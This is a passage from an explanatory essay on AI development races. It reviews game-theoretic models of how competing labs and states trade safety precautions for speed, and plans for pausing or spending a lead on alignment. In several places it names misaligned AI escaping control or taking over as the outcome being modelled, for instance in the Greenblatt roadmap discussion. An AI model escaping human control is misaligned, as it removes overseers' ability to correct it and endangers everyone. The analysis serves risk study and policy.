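| S | Everyone halts indefinitely | No fixed limit |

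The ten years in Plan A are part of a recommendation, so they aren't necessarily an estimate of how long alignment will take. But according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, considers loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions, because people would not be able to understand such fast-moving and unfamiliar systems or the work they do.

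Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and a co-author worked out Plan C in detail in a technical roadmap, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume a lead of one to 12 months and a company whose leaders are willing to slow down for several months but still inclined to press on. The company develops AI quickly until its systems can take over AI research and safety work, then pauses. It spends most of its lead making those systems aligned and good at safety work, then hands them the management of further AI development.

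The reason to wait is that more capable AI can do more safety work per month and gives researchers something closer to a superintelligence to study. Greenblatt and his co-author accept some risk of losing control along the way in return for a longer pause at the end. They say that because the lead is so short, the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

They also say when the pause should begin at a higher or lower level of capability. A company with a large lead could pause sooner, since it would still have time for a second pause. It could develop more capable systems before pausing if it could reliably control them and they sped up safety research. Greenblatt and his co-author doubt that they would speed it up, because people would have to understand the AI's findings before trusting them. Research could then go no faster than people could understand the findings,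 even with a smarter AI.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing first and being careful later. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a treaty would be very unstable because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first. He concludes that democracies should build a healthy lead and "cash in" parts of it when safety requires, perhaps by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by using a large fraction of their computing power for alignment. He thinks having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one "could easily make all the difference".

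This plan does not depend on trusting or inspecting a rival, and it saves the extra time for when researchers have the most informative models. If a treaty is impossible, a country that gives up its lead early may let someone less careful reach superintelligence first. But the plan works only if the lead is longer than the time alignment needs, and if the leader knows when to stop and does so.

The table compares three possible leads with three amounts of time that alignment might need once the leader stops.

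| Lead | Alignment needs 6 months | Alignment needs 2 years | Alignment needs 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months short | 21 months short | 117 months short |
| 12 months | 6 months to spare | 12 months short | 108 months short |
| 36 months | 30 months to spare | 12 months to spare | 84 months short |

The lead is long enough in only three of the nine cases, and two of those require a lead of three years. The average American lead over China is seven months, which would be enough, with one month to spare, if alignment needed six months. Even the longest lead in Epoch AI's range, 14 months, would be too short if alignment needed two years. The leading American companies are so close together that none of them could safely spend six months on alignment unless the others did too.

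In practice, a leader cannot use all of its lead. Greenblatt and his co-author would keep some in reserve so that the AI systems that take over the work have time to proceed safely. Theft could also erase much of the lead before the leader uses it, which is why Aschenbrenner made much better security part of his plan.

A lead can last longer than its length suggests if the rival depends on copying. Suppose a rival is 12 months behind and gets half of its progress from the leader's published or stolen work. When the leader pauses, the rival has less and less to copy. If its speed then falls by half, it needs 24 months to catch up. For this reason, the roadmap treats an early slowdown as having almost no downside when security is poor and China advances mostly by using leaked American work.

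It is hard to know when to stop, because a pause can come too early or too late. A leader that stops too early uses up its lead on models too weak to be informative, which was Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023. A leader that stops too late may already have a system it cannot control. Aschenbrenner thinks that in a fast intelligence explosion, only months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. If capability doubles every month, a company that recognises the right moment six weeks late has a system nearly three times as capable as it intended. Such a mistake is more likely if, as Pachocki has remarked, it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable an AI system is.

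Then the leader has to stop, at the moment when the prize is closest. Suppose that finishing now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that pausing first cuts the risk to 10%, whoever wins. The pause also gives a rival a 25% chance of overtaking. With the payoffs of the two-lab example, where *v* is the value of second place, finishing now is worth 0.8 and pausing is worth

0.9 × (0.75 + 0.25*v*).

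If *v* = 0, pausing is worth 0.675, so the leader goes ahead despite the higher risk. It pauses only if second place is worth more than about 56% of first place. If its lead were so long that no rival could overtake it, pausing would be worth 0.9, and the leader should pause whatever *v* is.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. He wants a lead because he believes that the first to superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage, which puts *v* close to 0. But a government that believes this will be the most reluctant to pause unless its lead is very secure, and it cannot know exactly how far behind its rival is. Aschenbrenner accepts that a country with a two-month lead would almost certainly keep racing, so he wants to lengthen the lead. That may be possible, but trying to do so could lead the rival to speed up too, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

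Greenblatt and his co-author don't expect companies to manage the pause well either. They predict that most will develop more capable AI too quickly and gradually lose track of what it is doing, without deciding to hand over control. They also mention a more drastic option in the roadmap, in which a responsible company stops making its AI more capable, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them its safety methods. They consider this politically unlikely because chief executives will want to stay ahead. The rivals also might not use the methods, especially if the safety tax were high.

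Lifland would reverse Aschenbrenner's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then push hard for an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing. The pause would use up part of the lead, which might otherwise have gone to alignment research at a more dangerous stage. A three-month pause would take almost half of the average lead. That would be well worth it if it led to an agreement lasting several years. If it failed, the United States would have about four months left.

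The American companies could also use the country's lead over China to slow down together. Amodei proposes that frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. The time they gained would last until Chinese developers caught up.

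## The basic race model: why developers cut safety to go faster

The labs in the two-lab example could only be careful or rush, but a real developer can choose anything in between. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution a developer will give up. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released it as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later papers extend its model or reach different conclusions by changing one of its assumptions.

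### Trading safety for speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

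For example, a team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 that chooses safety 0.2 and scores 0.4. The weaker team's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, although it doesn't require hostility. It is the first-mover prize, which was 1 − *v* in the two-lab example. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that *e* = 0.4 means a team considers a rival's win 40% as bad as a disaster. By the break-even rule, *e* is also the highest risk of disaster a team would accept to win rather than concede to a perfectly safe rival.

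The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. Dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest if μ = 1, but only a tenth as much if μ = 10.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This can happen because a developer may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position. In the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues look for, every team chooses the same *s* and wins with probability 1/*n*.

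Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. This has two effects:

- The team wins some races it would have lost, namely those in which its best rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is about ε/μ. Winning gives the team *s* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, a gain of *es*, so the expected gain is *es*ε/μ.
- In the races it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. It wins those races with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

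If the gain is larger than the loss, every team has a reason to cut. They all keep cutting until the two are equal, which happens when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, or

*s* = μ/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. Each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. But neither would stick to it, because a team that cut its safety slightly would gain twice as much from the better chance of winning as it would lose from the added risk.

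### What the teams know about each other

A team that knows its own capability, but not its rivals', can take it into account. Armstrong and colleagues show that a team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, that is *x*/2. When μ = 1, even the strongest possible team therefore chooses only 0.5, which is what every team chose when none of them knew anything. All the others choose less. A weak team will probably lose unless it is reckless, and recklessness costs it little because it would rarely have won otherwise. The winner's average capability is two thirds, so its average safety is one third and the risk of disaster is 67%.

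If every team's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its lead over the second-strongest team, Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. A leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2 if *e* = 1 and 0.4 if *e* = 0.5.

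Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. As long as μ is too small for any team to reach complete safety, the formulas are:

- Private information: 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))
- Public information: 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1))

For larger μ, the risk with private information is (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*). With public information, the risk is the expression above plus (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*). The table gives the results for μ = 1.

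| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout their model. This finding is of little practical use, because a developer cannot easily avoid learning how capable it is. Whether developers should reveal their capabilities to each other is a more practical question, and the answer varies.

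With two teams and *e* = 0.5, making capabilities public reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. A quarter of the time, the leader is more than 0.5 ahead and can be completely safe and still win, if it knows how far ahead it is. But with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, making capabilities public increases the risk from 33% to 42%. When teams know just their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close, which is more common.

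In the public-information case, two teams that are exactly level (Δ = 0) take no precautions at all, even if *e* is only 0.01 and they hardly care which of them wins. This happens because the higher score always wins in the model, so the smallest cut in precautions decides a level race. In real research, luck also affects who wins.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if *m* = 1, 77% if *m* = 6 and 98% if *m* = 20. *m* is high if the developer with the most chips will predictably win, and low if the outcome depends on who happens to find a missing idea.

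Luck makes level races much safer. Repeating the first-order argument with this formula shows that two exactly level states choose a safety of 2/(*em*). If *m* = 6, safety is 0.33 when *e* = 1 and complete when *e* is a third or less. More generally, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that as *m* approaches 0, neither state takes any risk, because cutting safety hardly improves its chances of winning.

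Luck also changes the case for openness. In an example with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. Below that, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities, because those that are far apart compete less and those that are close have less to gain from cutting corners. Secrecy may not help much even in a race without luck, where the 2013 formulas, with the same μ and *e*, give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private. The finding that ignorance of one's own capability is at least as safe as private knowledge of it still holds when luck is included.

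Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of information with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented that build-up. But disclosure can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower saw that the space race was close and gave speed a higher priority.

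They also use the atomic bomb to show what happens as a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and secrecy and spending then rose sharply. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which could explain much of the change by itself. The missile and satellite cases are weak evidence too, because they show countries speeding up without showing that they took fewer precautions.

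### More rivals

In the table, going from two teams to five always raises the risk. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the number of rivals affects the loss from a small cut in safety but not the gain. A team's own carelessness hurts it only if it would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. When capabilities are public, extra teams reduce the leader's expected advantage, which is μ/(*n* + 1).

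With private information, adding teams can instead lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak, reckless teams. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 3, the risk is 8% with two teams and 17% with five. With μ = 5, it is 3% with two and 1.3% with five. The two risks are equal at a μ of about 3.8, where both are about 5%, so in this example the extra teams reduce the risk only when it is already low.

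Each additional team in the model brings its own capability, so adding teams increases total talent as well as competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of competition from the effect of more resources. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to arrive first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

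They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. As Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they do so "because other firms are racing" and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. The logic is the same as in the suicide region, but here the firms choose how dangerous their AI is, and they all expect to lose from the race because there are too many competitors.

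Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom if there are fewer firms than this critical number and raises it if there are more. With few competitors, firms put enough of the extra money into safety to make AGI less dangerous. So in this model, heavy investment does not necessarily make AGI more dangerous, nor does cutting the supply of computing power necessarily make it safer.

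*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result about the number of rivals. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but bring it closer to an unknown threshold beyond which everyone suffers a catastrophe. The most reckless player determines the risk, even if it would have lost the competition. All players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, since a more careful player would reduce its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

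In this model, one player alone is safest, two are often the worst possible number, and further players reduce the recklessness. If victory is worth π times as much as a catastrophe is bad, a player's incentive to loosen its restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1)π/(*N*(*N* + π)),

where *N* is the number of players. When π = 0.1, this is about a third lower with five players than with two. The more players there are, the less likely it is that a small increase in strength will change who wins, while the added danger to the player itself is nearly the same. Two is the worst number only if π is below 1. When the prize is larger than that, recklessness peaks at three players or more.

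The disagreement is over whether a developer that loses the race can still cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI ends the race and that only its safety matters, which fits a superintelligence powerful enough to stop anyone from building another. Polborn assumes that a loser can cause the disaster too, which fits a world where several companies deploy similar systems and any one of them could escape control. Merging five developers into two would reduce the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' assumption but could increase it under Polborn's. Under both, having a rival is more dangerous than having none.

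If losers can do damage, the overall risk may also be higher than the table shows. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. For two teams with *e* = 1, μ = 1, no information and no luck, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if both sides' precautions count equally. But the loser may not deploy a dangerous system. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that a laggard does not deploy unless it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

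### What precautions cost

In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, differences in capability would matter twice as much relative to safety, which is equivalent to doubling μ. For two teams with *e* = 1, going from μ = 1 to μ = 2 cuts the risk from 50% to 0% with no information, from 67% to 33% with private information and from 67% to 42% with public information. Reducing how much safety slows a team down can therefore lower the risk a lot, even if the rivalry stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring approaches to AI in which cutting corners on safety brings little advantage.

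It is less realistic that every unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. The first precautions, such as running a standard set of tests, probably take little time, while the last ones could take years of research. Suppose a safety level of *s* slows a team by *s*² instead of *s*, so that complete safety slows it as much as before but the early steps slow it less. With no information, the teams cut safety until 2*s*² = μ/(*en*). Five teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 then choose a safety level of about 0.32 instead of 0.2, which lowers the risk from 80% to 68%. For two teams the risk is still 50%. More rivals and more enmity still make the race more dangerous, but teams are less ready to give up the precautions that slow them least.

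Some precautions may not put a developer at a disadvantage, because customers want them. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, argued that a developer whose system is full of useless or malicious programs will not get far, so developers need some kinds of safety just to build something that works. Suppose customer demand keeps every team's safety at 0.3 or above. The risk for five teams with *e* = 1 and no information then falls from 80% to 70%. The risk for two teams doesn't change, because they were already choosing 0.5. Commercial incentives help only if the race would otherwise have pushed safety below the level that customers demand.

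They also help only if customers pay for the right kind of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, because this is hard to separate from improving the product. But it argues that the companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that insults customers loses sales straight away, while one that behaves well until it is capable enough to take over loses none before the disaster. If *s* stands only for precautions against that kind of disaster, customers may pay for almost none of it, and the original model needs little correction.

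### How bad it is to lose

When *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Treasury Secretary Bessent came close to this view when he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, was near the opposite extreme. He wrote in his memoir that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk an atomic bomb destroying all life on Earth. According to a history that Polborn quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of that had been more than about three in a million, which corresponds to an *e* of about 0.000003.

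The model can handle a disaster that is much worse than losing. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −*D*, the break-even rule gives an enmity *e* of 1/(1 + *D*), and the rest of the model stays the same. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good (*D* = 1), *e* is 0.5, so the table's rows for *e* = 0.5 also describe a winner-takes-all race between teams that fear disaster this much.

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, *e* is 0.1. For two teams with μ = 1, the risk is then 0% with no information, 10% with public information and 39% with private information. Fear of disaster lowers the risk, but it remains high with private information because a team that became more careful would often lose to a weaker but less careful team.

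Unlike a player in the suicide region, a team in this model can make its own AI safer, and a worse disaster gives it more reason to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that expected safety stays the same or rises as the average damage from a disaster increases, regardless of what the states in their model know. Persuading developers that a disaster is likely to be terrible is therefore useful if they can still reduce the danger, but may not help if they can only choose whether to go first. Bova and colleagues show that a promise to share the winnings also reduces *e*.

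Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success, for which *e* would be above 1. The formula for teams without information suggests that these teams would cut safety even further.

### Choosing only once

The teams in the model choose a level of safety once and keep it until somebody wins. Another commenter in *AI arms race* objected that a lab may become much more careful if its leaders come to believe that its current or upcoming work could threaten humanity's existence. A warning like this would help most if it came while the lab still had time to act on it and if its rivals received it too.

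Developers that can change course can also respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms choose a speed at every date. The incentive to cut safety remains, because a developer can still gain by moving faster while its rival holds back, but the rival can respond by speeding up too if it can see what the developer is doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, information can make both sides better off by letting each base its conduct on the other's. So the finding that information raises the risk applies to races in which everyone chooses only once.

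## Races in which rivals watch and answer each other

The teams in the basic model cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms that can, where a catastrophe caused by either firm ends both firms' profits. They find that the firms may stop without outside enforcement, but this depends on how quickly each learns what the other is doing and how far it trusts the other to respond.

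### Stopping while a rival watches

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms develop at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it drops to zero once both stop.

Suppose the rival has stopped and the other firm is deciding whether to continue for another month. Continuing would raise its profit by, say, 5% in every later month, but the firm would also risk losing all of that profit, with a probability equal to the month's hazard. So the firm continues while the hazard is below 5% a month and stops when it reaches that level. The discount rate doesn't affect the decision, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profits.

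This rule also limits a race between two active firms. When the hazard reaches 5%, either firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms monitor each other perfectly and know each other to be rational, the race never goes past this point in equilibrium.

The limit may still be dangerous. If the hazard starts at 1% a month and doubles every six months, it reaches 5% after about 14 months. By then the firms have run a total risk of about 29%.

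Stronger rivalry raises the level of hazard at which firms stop. In one of the paper's examples, profit grows by 30% per unit of time if the two firms always split the market equally, so they stop when the hazard reaches 30%. If customers instead move towards the better product, so that a lead of one unit wins 73% of the market, the firms may keep going until the hazard reaches 80%.

### When news travels slowly

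Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. While the firm that stops first waits, its rival keeps taking its customers, and the rival's continued progress prolongs the hazard.

The table uses the paper's illustrative figures, with one unit of time equal to ten months. Each month, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 5% and its rival's progress lowers it by 2.5%. The hazard is 10% a month, the discount rate is 1%, and news takes 20 months on average. The values are in months of current profit.

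| What happens | Value to this firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 100 |
| The rival has stopped, and this firm stops when it finds out | 54.5 |
| This firm stops first, and its rival stops when it finds out | 32.4 |
| Both race forever | 11.8 |
| This firm stops, and its rival never does | 7.4 |

Even when news travels this slowly, stopping first is worth more than racing forever. It would be worth less only if the average delay were longer than 150 months. Racing forever would then be self-enforcing, even though both firms would be more than eight times better off if both stopped. An endless race would still not be inevitable, because there would also be equilibria in which both firms stop.

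A delay of 150 months is very long, but the threshold depends heavily on how patient the firm is. A firm that discounts the future at 5% a month, perhaps because it may run out of money, would tolerate a delay of only 30 months. Faster news does not remove all the waste, because each firm still prefers its rival to stop first (54.5 against 32.4), so both may hold out for a while after they should have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

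### Three zones of trust

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival will stop once it sees a reason to. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that assigns this only a probability *p* and fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Even a rational government would behave the same way if it thought loss of control was far-fetched.

Suppose both firms are supposed to stop today. A firm that does so gets 100 if its rival is rational and 7.4 if it is crazy. A firm that secretly carries on until it has proof of the other's stop gets 54.5 or 11.8. Stopping is better when

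100*p* + 7.4(1 − *p*) > 54.5*p* + 11.8(1 − *p*),

which requires a *p* of about 9%. Stopping first, with no common date, takes more trust. It is worth 32.4 if the rival is rational and 7.4 if not, compared with 11.8 for racing forever, so *p* must be just over 17%.

These two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

- Below 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in catastrophe, even if both firms are in fact rational.
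- Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17%, two rational firms become less and less likely to race forever. When *p* is 50%, the probability is at most about 4%.

The thresholds are low because a hazard of 10% a month makes racing nearly worthless. If the hazard were 6%, just above the gain from progress, the firms would race until disaster struck whenever *p* was below about 38%. Developers that see the danger as moderate therefore need much more trust in each other than developers that see it as extreme.

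More transparency can also make things worse before it makes them better. Faster news encourages a firm to stop first, because its rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by ignoring an agreed date and waiting for proof that the other side has stopped. In the paper's example, when *p* is about 8%, the firms can stop on a common date if news takes more than 23 months. If it takes between six and 23 months, they always race to ruin. If it takes less than six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

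### Danger that remains after stopping

All these results assume that the hazard disappears when development stops. This assumption fits a danger that comes from crossing an unknown threshold, but not one that comes from dangerous systems being in use. In a closing extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist at the highest level the firms have reached.

A firm that stops then still faces the hazard, λ, so its profits are worth their current level divided by *r* + λ, where *r* is the discount rate. Further progress lowers that value only by raising λ, so the firm stops when the proportional gain in profit falls to the monthly increase in the hazard divided by *r* + λ. If the hazard is constant, the firm never stops, even at a hazard of 10% a month, because progress doesn't add to the risk it already faces.

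A higher level of danger can even prolong the race. Suppose each month of progress adds 0.2 percentage points to the hazard and 5% to profits, and the discount rate is 1%. At a hazard of 2%, another month lowers the firm's future value by 0.2/(2 + 1), or 6.7%. That loss exceeds the 5% gain, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 10%, the firm has less future value left to lose. The loss is 0.2/(10 + 1), or 1.8%, so the firm carries on.

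### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give the two firms more freedom. Each can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any time, and can resume after a pause. Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely, and this safe level rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. The leading firm creates no hazard while it is at or below the safe level. Above that level, it creates a hazard that stays the same or grows as the gap widens, and that continues during a pause until the safe level catches up.

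A unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and a unit of its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. If both advance, both profits grow at α − β. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. They can both pace, which means advancing at speed *g* with no risk, or both race at speed 1. For each dollar of current profit, the two options are worth:

- Pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
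- Racing: 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good when the second denominator is at least as large as the first, which gives

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises during the race, λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the cutoff is 2% per unit of time. If the rates are annual, the firms want to pace together only when racing carries an effective hazard of at least 2% a year. Below that, they prefer a joint race to pacing, and either firm could do at least as well by racing alone as in a joint race, so pacing cannot last.

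A second cutoff determines whether racing is also stable. If a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races slows to speed *g* for a while, it loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard. The rival advances at the same speed either way, so β drops out. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 5% a year if α is 0.10 and β is 0.06.

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
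|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| From 2% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not a race in which both always go at full speed |

In the middle range, the same two firms could end up either racing or pacing. At a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 6%, pacing is worth 25 years of current profit and racing is worth 20, but neither firm can get the 25 by slowing down alone, so this is again an assurance game. The firms can sustain pacing with a threat that both will race forever once either has raced. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works in exactly the cases where pacing is worth more than racing.

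The firms must also start soon enough. If they are already above the safe level, they have to wait for safety to catch up while the hazard remains and their profits stay flat. With a constant hazard of 3%, they would wait up to about five years, so they would keep racing if safety needed ten.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth. If *g* is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the lower cutoff falls from 2% to 0.4%. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the safe level, the racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

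The model assumes that firms care about a catastrophe only because it ends their profits, so any concern for the rest of the world would make pacing easier. It also assumes that the rate *g* is the same whatever the firms do, so a firm cannot raise it by moving staff to safety research. If Pachocki is right that advances in alignment depend on advances in AI, slowing capability research would slow safety progress too, and pacing would achieve less than the model suggests.

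### Hidden models

A company can race in secret if it keeps its best models to itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this case by assuming that each firm sees only what its rival has deployed, and that there is a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that starts racing therefore goes unnoticed for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

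If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot pace, however short the lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can pace at any lag, although racing remains an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. With the figures above, the longest lag that allows pacing is 1.7 years at a constant hazard of 2.2%, 4.3 years at 2.5% and 9.1 years at 3%.

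AI companies usually deploy their models much sooner than that, but their business also changes faster than these figures assume. If profits, hazard and discounting all moved ten times as fast, every period in the model would be a tenth as long. The longest lags would be about two, five and 11 months, and the longest acceptable pause would be six months instead of five years. Outside evaluators who work within the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

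Observation helps in these races because a firm can respond to what it sees, whereas in one-shot models, such as the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information could raise the risk. A firm's restraint can lead its rivals to hold back too, but a sprint can provoke them to sprint as well. The same news, such as a rival's benchmark score, could have either effect, depending on whether developers can still change course and whether they expect each other to respond.

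### Safer technology and desperate laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states whose knowledge of a dangerous technology grows unpredictably. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A state that is behind may catch up, and both states suffer if either causes a disaster.

A laggard that would otherwise wait gambles on a version it does not understand if the states are very hostile and it is fairly close to the leader. If it catches up, danger falls because it no longer has to gamble to stay in the race. In the basic model, by contrast, level races are the most dangerous when capabilities are public.

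Making the technology safer can also increase the total risk. In an example in a preliminary draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has some chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries to use it. If that chance is above about 20%, the leader and the laggard both hold back. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard holds back. Below 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. An improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to stop holding back. Once they have, further improvements reduce the total risk.

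The same thing can happen in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. When racing carries a hazard of 3% a year, two firms pace and face no risk. If researchers halve that hazard, it falls below the 2% cutoff, so the firms race and face a hazard of 1.5% a year. Research that moves the safe level forward faster makes pacing more attractive, but research that only makes going beyond that level less dangerous makes racing more attractive.

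### When states would choose a moratorium

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose only once whether to race or pause, so they cannot answer each other. They still face the same problem of trust, and the model calculates how much each must fear a catastrophe before it would pause.

A state that wins safely gets 1, a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. For two equally capable states, a joint pause is stable if *C* is above

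3.33*W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) − 1,

where *B* measures how much racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses. Pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races if *C* is above 2.83*W*(e^*B* − 1) − 1. The table applies these formulas to the three cases that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Value of losing safely | Chance that a racing state beats an equal that pauses | A joint pause is stable if *C* is above | A state pauses whatever its rival does if *C* is above |
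|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

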